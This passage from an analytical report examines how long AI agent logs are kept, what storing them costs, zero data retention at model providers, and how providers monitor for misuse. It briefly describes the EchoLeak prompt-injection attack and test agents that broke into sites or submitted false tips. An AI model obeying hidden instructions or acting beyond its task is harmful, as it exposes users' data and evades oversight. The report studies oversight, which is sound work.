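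Another option is to delete the content early and keep the metadata, such as the time, the tool and the site visited. Anthropic does something like this for its business customers, keeping the activity feed for six years and chats for whatever period the customer sets. Metadata is less useful but less dangerous to hold. If it has a fifth of the value and a tenth of the daily cost in the worked example, the best period for keeping it rises from 127 days to 169.

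Metadata alone might have been enough in Philadelphia. An entry showing that a test model had submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com would have been a good reason to call the police, who had the text of the submission. The entry would have been much less useful if the police had deleted their spam. The name of a website may also be as sensitive as anything the agent wrote there.

A company can also keep everything for a short time and extend the period for records that a person or an automated system flags, as Anthropic does with its two-year period for flagged content. Suppose the default is 30 days and the system promptly flags 80% of the records that someone will later need. Of the needed records it doesn't flag, 39% are needed within the 30 days, so the company still has 88% of all needed records when someone needs them. Keeping every record for 127 days would achieve the same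 result but require storing far more records.

The real figure would probably be lower, because people often take longest to notice the incidents that an automated system misses, and a flag can't extend the retention of a record that no longer exists. No one at Anthropic spotted the false tip in the first 30 days, and the company's July search missed the January break-in.

Flagging also affects many people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's large search found four incidents, and its first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for a closer look. Keeping only the flagged transcripts would save storage, since they make up about 2% of the data. But the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and ordinary agents use the web all the time, so the same filter might flag most of what customers' agents do.

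### The privacy objection to long periods

Privacy advocates can object that *h* grows with the period. A firm that creates 1,000 records a day holds 30,000 under a 30-day rule, 127,000 under a 127-day rule and about 2.2 million after six years. A single breach could expose all of them, and a larger store is a more attractive target. Managers would also be more tempted to reuse it for other purposes, such as checking how an employee spends her time. Much of the harm would fall on people who never used the agent and don't know the record exists, so the company has little reason to count it. Doubling the total daily cost in the worked example to account for these harms would shorten the best period from 127 days to 86.

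Supporters of longer periods can reply that deletion doesn't always protect these people. If an agent forwards someone's private email to the wrong address, that person needs the record to find out what happened, and quick deletion may mainly protect the company that made the mistake. Supporters can also argue for lowering the risk per day instead of the number of days. Encrypting the records, removing names and limiting who can open them reduce *h*, which allows a longer period for the same total harm.

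The reply is convincing for records of what an agent did to other people, but less so for records of everything it happened to read along the way. The small chance of an investigation is a poor reason to keep millions of strangers' messages for years. Encrypting the records doesn't help much if the company can still unlock them whenever it wants, and storage limitation applies to encrypted personal data too.

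The engineering firm could keep the call that placed the drill-bit order and the merchant's reply for as long as it keeps invoices. It could keep the other steps for six months, which would have covered the 72 days in the Philadelphia case but not the January break-in. It could delete the text of the workshop manager's email from the record after 30 days, provided the original is still in the inbox.

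## How much data agents generate and what it costs to store

A long agent run produces about a megabyte of new text, which costs a tiny fraction of a cent a month to store. The same run can leave more than a hundred megabytes if the software logs every prompt in full, because each prompt repeats nearly everything that came before it. How far storage cost justifies deleting records early depends mostly on whether a company keeps only the new text or every full prompt.

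### Estimating the volume

Model providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for English is four bytes per token. Suppose a run takes *N* steps and each step adds *k* new tokens, including both model output and tool results. A log of only the new material contains *kN* tokens. A log of every prompt contains *kN*(*N* + 1)/2 tokens, because the *n*th prompt contains the text from *n* steps.

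If an agent runs for 200 steps and each step adds 1,500 tokens, a log of only the new material holds 300,000 tokens, or 1.2 MB. A log of the full prompt at every step holds 30.15 million tokens, or 120.6 MB. The full-prompt log is (*N* + 1)/2 times as large as the other, where *N* is the number of steps, regardless of *k*, the number of tokens each step adds.

The number of steps an agent takes varies a lot. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 40 turns on a standard set of coding tasks in one configuration, and 5 with the agent's planning feature switched off. At 1,500 tokens a step, storing the full prompt from every step would take 4.9 MB for 40 steps and 90 KB for 5. An agent that processes a loan application might make hundreds of calls, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

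Some software limits the growth by capping prompt size. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that with a fixed cap, the total grows in proportion to *N* instead of *N*². With a cap of 100,000 tokens, the 200-step run would log at most 67 MB. Splitting the work among several agents also reduces the total, because each one starts with a short history. In a crafting game that *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) used as a test, a single agent read about 1,022,000 tokens, while an agent that delegated parts of the task to copies of itself read 184,000.

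Screenshots can take up more space than this text. If an agent takes one 200 KB screenshot per step, a plausible size for a compressed image, the run produces 40 MB of images and 1.2 MB of new text. If every prompt includes every screenshot so far and the log keeps every prompt, the log will contain 20,100 images and take up about 4.1 GB.

A fleet that makes *R* runs a day, with *s* bytes of screenshots per step, generates *RN*(4*k* + *s*) bytes of new material a day. At 10,000 runs a day, the example produces 12 GB of new text, or 412 GB with screenshots. Logging every prompt would take 1.2 TB a day for the text alone and 41 TB with the repeated screenshots.

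### Measured sizes

Real usage shows the same pattern, with a smaller ratio. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's coding agent. The 3,723 model calls used 992.5 million tokens, of which 94.75% were earlier context reread from a cache and only about 52 million were fresh input or output. At four bytes per token, storing the full prompts and replies would take about 4 GB, roughly 19 times the 0.2 GB needed for the fresh material alone. The true ratio is probably higher, since some input counted as fresh was likely old text that had dropped out of the cache. A typical call added about 1,200 tokens, close to the 1,500 in the example, but a few very large calls raised the average to 14,000.

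The ratio of total input to fresh input may be higher for the heaviest users. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that producing the paper took eight days of agent work and 1.66 billion input tokens, about 34 times the fresh input.

Most of the repeated text in the engineer's prompts came from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task. A full-prompt log of one small task may therefore contain unrelated work from earlier in the session, and sharing it with someone entitled to see only that task's record could reveal the other work too. When the agent delegated work to subagents, the main transcript counted only each subagent's last model call, which understated their token use tenfold. The other calls were recorded in separate files, which a retention policy could easily miss.

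The amount of data an agent leaves on disk also depends on the software that runs its loop. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent frameworks, the packages developers use to build agents, the same model, tools and tasks. In one test, the agents answered questions about 600 KB of documents. Six frameworks got every answer right. Five of them left between 0.32 MB and 5.10 MB on disk per task, and the sixth saved nothing.

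In a harsher test, the agent read the same 2 KB file 200 times. The formula predicts about 40 MB of repeated file text if the software saves the full history after each reading. The three frameworks that did this stored 56, 102 and 323 MB. The last figure is probably so high because that framework saved several snapshots per reading. Keeping only the newest snapshot would have cut the 56 MB to 0.6 MB.

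Averages can mislead a company budgeting for storage, because the amount of data varies widely between tasks. Yu and colleagues also measured eight tasks from a real system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 0.7 MB of data, but one left 131 MB, including a 42 MB workbook the user had supplied. The agent delivered 2.6 MB of files in that task. Among 108 published sets of coding-agent results, the average record per task ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB, with no detectable link between size and success.

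Records of actions alone are much smaller. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype whose compressed log of an eight-event run takes about 1.1 KB. At that size, 10,000 runs a day for 30 days would need about 330 MB. That excludes the tool responses and documents the agent read, and storing them too could multiply the total by 10 to 100.

Logging slows agents down very little. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), tracing added 0.1% to response times, and the traces averaged 4.6 MB per request. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check and record a tool call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

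### What storage costs

A company can put its logs in a searchable log service, which indexes text as it arrives, or in object storage, which stores files without indexing their text. Archive storage is a cheaper form of object storage for rarely opened files. AWS's price page for its log service, *Amazon CloudWatch*, lists a charge of $0.50 to take in a gigabyte and $0.03 a month for each gigabyte of compressed data. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, lists Amazon's ordinary object storage at $0.023 per gigabyte a month and its cheapest archive at $0.00099.

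The table gives the monthly bill for the fleet that does 10,000 runs a day, once it has built up six months of records. It assumes that text in the log service compresses to a fifth of its size, as in AWS's examples, and that screenshots don't compress further. It leaves out volume discounts and charges for requests, retrieval and transfer.

| Record | New data per month | Searchable log service | Object storage | Archive storage |
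|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.36 TB | $193 | $50 | $2 |
| New text and screenshots | 12.4 TB | $8,400 | $1,700 | $73 |
| Text of every prompt | 36.2 TB | $19,400 | $5,000 | $215 |

Most of the log service's bill is for ingestion, the charge for taking data in, which accounts for $180 of the $193 in the first row. Storing a gigabyte of text for about seven years costs as much as ingesting it, so cutting the retention period from six months to one would save the fleet only $11 a month. AWS also offers a cheaper class of log, with fewer features, that costs $0.25 per gigabyte to ingest.

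With object storage, the main cost is usually the storage itself, since Amazon doesn't charge for data arriving from the internet. Very small files are an exception. At $0.005 per 1,000 writes, the rate in an example in AWS's *Amazon S3*, saving each step as a separate file would cost the fleet $300 a month in write charges, six times the cost of storing the new text. Small files are even less suited to the archive, because AWS bills an extra 40 KB of metadata for each one, nearly seven times the size of a 6 KB step. Combining each run's steps into one file avoids most of these charges.

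The archive also charges for at least 180 days of storage, even if a company deletes a file after 30. Those 180 days cost 0.6 cents per gigabyte, which is still less than the 2.3 cents for 30 days in ordinary object storage.

Getting data out can cost more than keeping it. Restoring a file from the archive costs around $0.02 per gigabyte at the standard speed, plus the price of a temporary copy. Sending a gigabyte out over the internet, known as egress, costs $0.09 in AWS's examples, as much as keeping it in the archive for seven and a half years. At that rate, sending the 1.2 MB from one run would cost about a hundredth of a cent, but moving the fleet's six-month log of full prompts to another company would cost about $19,500. AWS says customers in the EU can ask for lower transfer rates in some cases under the European Data Act.

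### Does cost prevent retention?

A company that can afford to run an agent can also afford to keep its text. The 200-step run requires the model to read about 30 million tokens, which would cost $3 even at a hypothetical low price of 10 cents per million. Storing the run's new text for six months in ordinary object storage would cost less than a fiftieth of a cent, and storing every prompt in full would cost under 2 cents.

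Storage costs also barely affect the choice of retention period. The earlier example of that choice assumed a total cost of $0.001 a day. Storing the new text for a day costs about a thousandth of that, so nearly all of the $0.001 would have to be expected harm from leaks and misuse.

Cost is a better reason for deleting screenshots. If the fleet logged every prompt with all its earlier screenshots, six months of records would cost about $170,000 a month in object storage, before discounts. In the log service, ingestion alone would cost about $620,000 a month. A company might reasonably decide to delete everything after a week, but it would do better to store each image once instead of 100 times.

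Companies also pay for labour, which cloud price lists don't cover. Someone has to control access to the records, find the right ones when a customer asks, and delete them on time. Yu and colleagues argue that retention obligations are a bigger concern than the cost of disks. I expect this work to burden a small company more than a large one, because much of it is the same for a thousand records as for a million.

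### Ways to keep less

A company can shrink its records in several ways, but each limits what an investigator can later recover. The sizes below are for the 200-step run without screenshots.

| Method | Size | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every prompt | 120.6 MB | Nothing the model read |
| Keep only new material | 1.2 MB | The exact prompt, if the software changed the history without logging the change |
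| Compress the new material | About 0.24 MB | Nothing, but searching is slower |
| Keep one run in ten | 0.12 MB on average | Everything about the other nine runs |
| Keep a 500-word summary | About 3 KB | Exact wording, and whatever the summary omits or gets wrong |
| Keep a hash of each step | 6.4 KB | All text that nobody kept elsewhere |

Storing only the new material is the best of these, because software can usually rebuild each prompt from the saved pieces. Yu and colleagues tested this on six frameworks by recording 194 model calls and comparing them with what the frameworks had saved. They could rebuild the conversation behind every call, but only two of the six frameworks had saved the agent's standing instructions. A company using one of the other four would also need to keep old versions of its code or settings.

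Reconstructing the model's input from logs is harder when the software edits the history during a run. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) examines coding agents that shorten or remove earlier turns to save tokens. If the log contains the original tool result but not the later edit, an investigator may wrongly conclude that a warning in that result was still in the model's input when it acted.

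Lossless compression works very well on repetitive logs. Yu and colleagues estimate that it would shrink the 5.10 MB record from their document test to about 0.04 MB, but reading any part of it would require unpacking the whole archive. They also tried storing each block of text once and replacing the repeats with references, which made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller and left individual blocks readable. This makes deletion harder because several people's records may share one block. Removing one person's reference leaves the text in place, and the company must check whether any other record still needs the block before deleting it.

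Sampling is fine for estimating error rates but poor for investigating incidents. If Anthropic had kept a random tenth of its test transcripts, it would have had a 34% chance of keeping at least one of the four that recorded break-ins. Sampling also makes it harder to join records across companies. If five companies each independently kept a random tenth of their records, only one in 100,000 tasks involving all five would have a complete trace. They could raise that to one in ten by using a shared trace identifier to select the same tasks.

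Summarising is a poor way to save money. At the same hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, having a model read the run's new text would cost 3 cents, about 180 times the cost of storing that text for six months. Summarising would also lose details that matter. The summary "ordered drill bits from the cheapest supplier" would be accurate whether the agent ordered 50 or 500. Privacy is a better reason to summarise, since a summary can leave out the personal details in the emails an agent read.

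A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to a long text. If the engineering firm kept only a hash of its order, it could check whether the merchant's copy was genuine, but it couldn't recover the order if the merchant had deleted it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its design, which stores hashes separately from the content. If the content disappears, the hash shows only that a log existed. Hashes of short text also protect privacy poorly, because someone could calculate the codes for "50" and "500" and see which matches.

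### Who pays and who needs the record

The company that stores a record normally pays for it. The model provider pays for its abuse-monitoring log, the merchant for its order history, and the deployer for its own log, either directly or through its orchestration platform subscription. Customers pay more of the bill when they hold the records themselves. The framework's developer also affects the bill without paying it, because many deployers never change the default settings. At 10,000 tasks a day, the heaviest framework that Yu and colleagues tested would generate 51 GB a day with its default settings, but 3.1 GB if it kept only the conversation history.

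The person who later needs an agent's record is often outside the company that stores it, such as a job applicant the agent rejected or the owner of a website it broke into. These people can't offer to pay for storage in advance because they don't yet know that anything has happened to them. The company therefore pays the full cost of keeping a record that may mainly benefit outsiders.

When a company shares its traces with several monitoring accounts, AWS provides the first copy free and bills the company for any further copies. A platform that already sends traces to its customer would therefore have to pay to send them to an independent auditor as well, though the charge is small. In AWS's example, a second copy of 148,800 traces costs 74 cents.

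AWS also lets the owner of stored files charge readers for requests and data transfer. That would be a sensible way to handle an auditor who wants to copy millions of records, but it wouldn't cover the cost of storing them. Charging an individual would be harder to justify on cost grounds, since sending even the full 120.6 MB log costs about a cent. Any larger fee would have to cover the staff time needed to find the record and remove other people's data from it.

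Storage is already cheap, so subsidising it would probably do little to make companies keep records that might be used against them. A legal minimum retention period would do more, and would add little to their storage bills. If the engineering firm ran 20 ten-step tasks every working day, six months of new text would be about 150 MB and cost less than a cent a month to store.

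## Zero data retention and what it leaves behind

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a model provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after answering. Businesses have to apply for it. OpenAI decides which customers qualify and makes them responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Anthropic enables ZDR for one organisation at a time, so a company that sets up a second organisation under the same account has to ask again. Anthropic's ordinary ZDR arrangement, which it now calls "Legacy ZDR", normally excludes its strongest models.

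### One request, step by step

Suppose the engineering firm's platform has ZDR with OpenAI, and its agent is halfway through the drill-bit order. The platform sends OpenAI the history so far, including the workshop manager's email and the model's encrypted earlier reasoning. A developer can set "store" to true in a request to have OpenAI save the response for later use, but under ZDR, OpenAI treats the setting as false.

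OpenAI then decrypts the earlier reasoning in memory, without writing it to disk, and discards it after generating the reply. It encrypts any new reasoning and sends it back to the customer, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). Automated systems also check for misuse, but OpenAI keeps the text out of its abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the ordinary checks under ZDR apply to each interaction separately, so they can miss a harmful pattern spread over several requests.

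Some technical data lasts longer than the request. For up to 24 hours, OpenAI may keep encrypted numbers that the model computed from the prompt, to avoid processing the same text twice. Anthropic holds similar data in memory until the cache expires. If a developer requires replies in a fixed format, Anthropic also caches the developer's description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use, and it warns healthcare customers not to put patient information in the description. OpenAI's background mode, which lets software submit a long task and collect the answer later, keeps the response on disk for about ten minutes.

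Like ZDR, OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and replies out of the abuse-monitoring log, but it lets the developer control the store setting, so OpenAI normally still saves responses. A customer can choose either arrangement for its whole organisation and then turn it off for a single project, so a company that truthfully says it has ZDR may still have a project with ordinary retention.

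### Agent features that ZDR doesn't cover

ZDR works best for programs that send text and get text back. Agents often need data to persist between requests, and most features that store it are ineligible for ZDR. At OpenAI, these include saved conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files and vector stores (document collections indexed for search by meaning). Customers still have to delete that data themselves. The same applies to transcripts from Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents, although with a self-hosted version the transcripts stay with the customer.

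The table shows how this would affect the drill-bit agent if the platform built it on an eligible Claude model. The platform runs the agent's loop on its own servers but uses several of Anthropic's features.

| Part of the agent | Does Anthropic store data under ZDR? | How the platform could avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | No, apart from the exceptions below | Nothing to change |
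| Parts list uploaded as a file | Yes, until deletion or a set expiry | Put the list in the prompt |
| Email search through Anthropic's MCP connector | Yes, under its standard policy | Connect to the email server from its own software |
| Price comparison in Anthropic's code sandbox | Yes, for up to 30 days | Run the code on its own servers |
| Supplier pages read with a recent web tool | Yes, by default | Turn off the tool's dynamic filtering |
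| Order placed through a browser the platform runs | No | Nothing to change |

The web tool is the easiest exception to miss. Versions from February 2026 onwards filter web pages by default with code that runs in the sandbox, which is not eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). A developer who upgrades the tool without changing this default loses ZDR coverage for part of the agent.

Anthropic usually doesn't block such requests, and it tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block them. It does reject requests for most ineligible features from customers using its separate arrangement for US health data. Anthropic also disables certain features that need storage when enterprise customers use its coding agent under ZDR, but ZDR doesn't cover developers who sign in with a personal account.

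Other companies have different retention rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers to set "store" to false themselves. Google's CodeMender agent, which finds and fixes faults in code, keeps encrypted session data for up to seven days so that it can resume long scans, but clears the source code within seconds of finishing. Some agents don't work without storage. CircleCI's *Chunk now alerts you when OpenAI Zero Data Retention prevents fix generation* says that its Chunk agent can't diagnose unreliable software tests for customers whose OpenAI account has ZDR.

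Most alternatives in the table move work to the platform's own machines. A ZDR-compatible agent therefore tends to leave its files and history with the customer, who decides whether to save them when the task ends.

### Exceptions for safety and law

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it may also keep data when the law requires it. It also retains the results of its safety classifiers, so it may still have a label describing a conversation after discarding the conversation. Customers who wanted to challenge the label would need their own copy of the conversation.

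OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. Even under zero data retention, it keeps any image the scan flags so that a person can review it. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind, but the scan can also flag innocent images, and a reviewer may then see a picture that the customer expected OpenAI to discard.

*Position*, a 2025 paper on privacy in language models, criticizes security exceptions in general, arguing that all major providers keep them broad enough to override their deletion policies. The risk to ZDR customers probably depends on their work. A security firm whose agents test systems for weaknesses is more likely to trigger a misuse classifier than one whose agents order drill bits, and its prompts may be more sensitive too.

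ZDR doesn't bind outside tools such as the email server, and even the provider's deletions are hard for customers to check. Customers can measure what leaves their computers, but they have to trust the provider, or an auditor, about what happens to it afterwards. In July 2026 a researcher found that SpaceXAI's Grok Build coding agent was uploading customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI said it never kept code from ZDR customers and promised to delete everyone else's uploads, but it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

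### The record missing after an incident

Investigators need much of what zero data retention discards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. One example it gives is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. To learn why the assistant complied, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. The paper acknowledges that a full investigation may not be possible under zero data retention.

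A court order can't recover text that a provider never stored. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer and ordinary API content in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect data from ZDR customers because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. Someone harmed by a ZDR customer's agent would likewise be unable to get the agent's prompts from the provider.

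Under zero data retention (ZDR), the only full record of the model's inputs and outputs is the log kept by the deployer or its platform, and that log may not exist. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes a tracing service that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and handovers by default, but organisations under ZDR can't use it. Anthropic's transcript archive for administrators likewise doesn't capture sessions on employees' computers under ZDR. A company that chooses ZDR can therefore lose its own most convenient log as well as the provider's.

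Even when a log exists, it may lack the model's reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, recommends saving that reasoning. In OpenAI's example of a request for a joke, reasoning made up 128 of the 148 tokens the model generated. Customers can get a summary of the reasoning but not the full text. A ZDR customer can save the encrypted version, but would need OpenAI's help to read it. If the customer discards it, neither company can recover it.

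Others may also dispute the deployer's log, because the deployer controls the evidence about its own conduct. Suppose the merchant receives an order for 500 drill bits and the platform's log shows that the model asked for 50. The fault could lie in the platform's ordering software, or someone could have edited the log. An ordinary provider log could show what the model wrote, as long as someone checked before it expired. Under ZDR, the provider may have only billing and usage data. If those data showed 15 requests and the platform's log contained 12, investigators would know some were missing, but they couldn't tell from the count whether the model had written 50 or 500.

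### Arguments for keeping nothing at the provider

Losing the provider's log may matter less than it seems, because the log usually lasts only 30 days and can expire before anyone looks at it, as it would have in the Philadelphia case.

The case for confidentiality is also strong. OpenAI's customers use its models with health data, financial records and unpublished research, and letting a provider keep this material could break their obligations to patients or clients. Stored prompts can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit even if the provider never reads them. Insiders could also misuse them, according to meshintelligence's *Who Reads Your Prompts*. Ordinary API customers faced these risks under the 2025 court order, which required OpenAI to keep content it would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September, but it still held some data from the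 preceding months.

Zero data retention reduces the harm from a breach at the provider, which could otherwise expose many customers at once. If every customer keeps its own log, the data is still at risk, but a single breach exposes fewer customers. Some small companies may protect their logs less well than OpenAI or Anthropic would, so the total risk doesn't necessarily fall.

A deployer can also keep a better log than the provider by recording which employee made the request, who approved the purchase and what its own software did after the model replied. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that deployers may be unable to monitor everything, including context that users supply. It adds that removing names from logs doesn't fully protect privacy, because attackers can sometimes still identify people.

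Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules for ZDR could reduce misuse. Such rules would help keep criminals out but would do less to prevent accidents, since a carefully vetted hospital can still deploy an agent that misreads an email.

Confidentiality is a good reason for the provider not to keep a copy, but a weaker reason for nobody to keep one. Providers could make a customer-held log a condition of zero data retention, and OpenAI now offers a version that requires storage under the customer's control. The text is so cheap to store that cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle.

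### Do ZDR customers keep their own logs?

Some customers with zero data retention keep their own logs, but no published survey appears to have measured how many. The closest figure comes from a TrueFoundry survey of more than 200 business AI leaders whose organisations were running agents. TechIntelPro's *TrueFoundry* (2026) reports that 76% lacked unified logging across their models and agents. The survey didn't single out customers with zero data retention, and a company without unified logs may still have separate ones. TrueFoundry also sells software for managing companies' AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding the problem.

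Some products combine ZDR with logging. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* has zero-retention agreements with model providers but also keeps an audit trail for the customer. Tableau, a data analysis product that uses the same system, logs prompts and responses for customers on one of its paid plans. LiveKit, a platform for voice agents, requires its model providers to meet its ZDR standard but offers a debugging feature that stores transcripts and audio for 30 days. ZDR covers only what the model provider keeps, so conversations with such an agent may still be stored elsewhere.

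By contrast, DigitalOcean, a cloud company, has a ZDR arrangement with OpenAI and says it doesn't store agents' inputs or outputs when customers use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Customers who build their own applications choose where to keep that data. If the engineering firm used OpenAI's models through such a service and saved only the order confirmation, there might be no record of why its agent chose that supplier.

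## How AI providers review agent activity for misuse

Model providers search their abuse-monitoring logs for customers who use AI for fraud, hacking and other banned purposes. Automated systems scan the text first, and employees normally open a conversation only after a system flags it.

### From classifier to ban

Suppose the engineering firm's platform runs its drill-bit agent on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, under the standard terms. Classifiers check each request in real time. Anthropic then keeps the prompt and reply for 30 days so that other automated systems can compare them with earlier requests and with activity on other accounts.

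| Stage | Who or what examines the text | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each request | Classifiers | The current prompt and reply |
| Analysis across requests | Automated systems | All retained prompts and replies |
| Human review | A small group of approved employees | Conversations opened through a controlled process, usually after a flag |
| Investigation | Threat investigators | Activity linked to a suspect, plus information from outside |

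By default, no employee can read the retained conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When a reviewer opens one, a tamper-proof log records the access, and the reviewer can't suppress the entry. The entry can't show whether the reviewer had a good reason to look. Eligible customers can add audit logs that cover reviewers' access. Other customers have no obvious way to learn that someone has read their agent's transcript.

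Anthropic's promise to customers about human access to conversations has become weaker since June 2026. The original version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, allowed access only if a conversation was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. It also said that reviewers' tools prevented copying, downloading and exporting. The current version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen, and leaves out the sentence about reviewers' tools. Anthropic's practice may not have changed.

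Besides flags, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists leads from its enforcement team, partner organisations and public sources as starting points for investigations. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved and sometimes shares its findings with the authorities. It may keep flagged content for up to two years.

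Banned users can appeal, but the company that banned them decides the appeal. If a user appeals after two months, Anthropic may still have the flagged conversation but have deleted the ordinary ones around it, which might have shown that the work was lawful. The engineering firm would be worse off because its platform holds the account. If Anthropic banned the platform over another customer's activity, the firm's agent would stop working, and the firm would have no account of its own for which to appeal.

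### Misuse that only shows across requests

Some requests look harmless until they are seen together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is common, but together they could point to a planned break-in.

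Those three topics are related because security professionals ask about all of them at work, so many of the users who match the pattern will be doing their jobs. If the topics were unrelated, and 1 in 100 users asked about each in a given month, only one in a million would ask about all three, and the combination would be a much stronger signal than any single question.

A monitoring system can make this comparison only if it still has the first question when the later ones arrive, so a system with a 30-day log can't directly compare requests sent more than 30 days apart.

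Attackers can also spread their activity over many accounts. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would be unremarkable for a single user.

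Past records also help providers detect stolen credentials. The thief's requests come from a legitimate customer's account, so a provider may notice the theft only because the account starts behaving differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who attacked other organisations for about three weeks using one stolen API key, a credential that lets software call the model. A provider that deleted records after 30 days would have had the complete record of those three weeks for only about nine days after the last request.

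A provider could instead keep only the classifiers' labels, but the classifiers might not label the question about remote access, and the provider would then have nothing to compare with the later requests.

Software can also reduce how much people need to read. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. Analysts then see descriptions of the larger groups, with private details removed. Anthropic has used Clio to study how people use Claude and to find misuse. In one case, it helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio limits what employees see, but it still needs access to the conversations.

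### The Covered Models rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version with extra safeguards. Anthropic calls models under this rule "Covered Models", and the rule applies on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company added Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

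The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which could no longer use Anthropic's best models on those terms. Consumers and most businesses saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

Anthropic argued that more capable models could do more damage if misused and that some attacks could be detected only by examining many requests together. Its examples included state espionage, data extortion, and attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. It also wanted to catch people who steal a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, employees or clients. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, says Anthropic had already seen such attacks and caught several only by examining requests together.

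In the risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that "customers who have come to expect zero retention" would dislike the rule and that it would pose real risks to the company's business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic still considered retention essential for stopping sophisticated attacks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* denies that the company wanted the data for training and says Anthropic has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

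A ZDR customer who tries to use a Covered Model without special permission gets an error message. To clear the error, an administrator must turn on data retention for a workspace, a separate area within the customer's account. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, the administrator must also accept extra terms, and Anthropic may then access the workspace's data for safety and security purposes. Retention applies only to later requests, and the customer's other workspaces keep ZDR. A law firm could therefore use an older model for client files in a ZDR workspace and Fable for its marketing in a workspace with retention. But the firm can't turn retention off again if that second workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys.

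Some customers declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, did not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Banks, law firms and drug companies often face regulations that limit who may see their information. Anthropic says customers told it that if one more company also held their sensitive data, they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. They also wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

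Individual developers objected to the scope of the 30-day retention requirement and its exceptions. One user in lebovic's discussion thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that "all traffic" could mean nearly the whole codebase for someone using a coding agent. Anthropic's list of policies now describes the 30 days as a minimum.

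The security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, endorsed the rule in June. Their statements appear in another copy of the discussion, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for being open about how it handles the data. By September, Stripe had also welcomed a plan to let it keep the logs in its own cloud account. These statements are weak evidence of what customers in general thought, because Anthropic used them to promote its policies.

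*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the September plan as a retreat after pushback from businesses. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November, business customers could keep the records on their own servers. Anthropic also offered eligible customers limited-time zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests.

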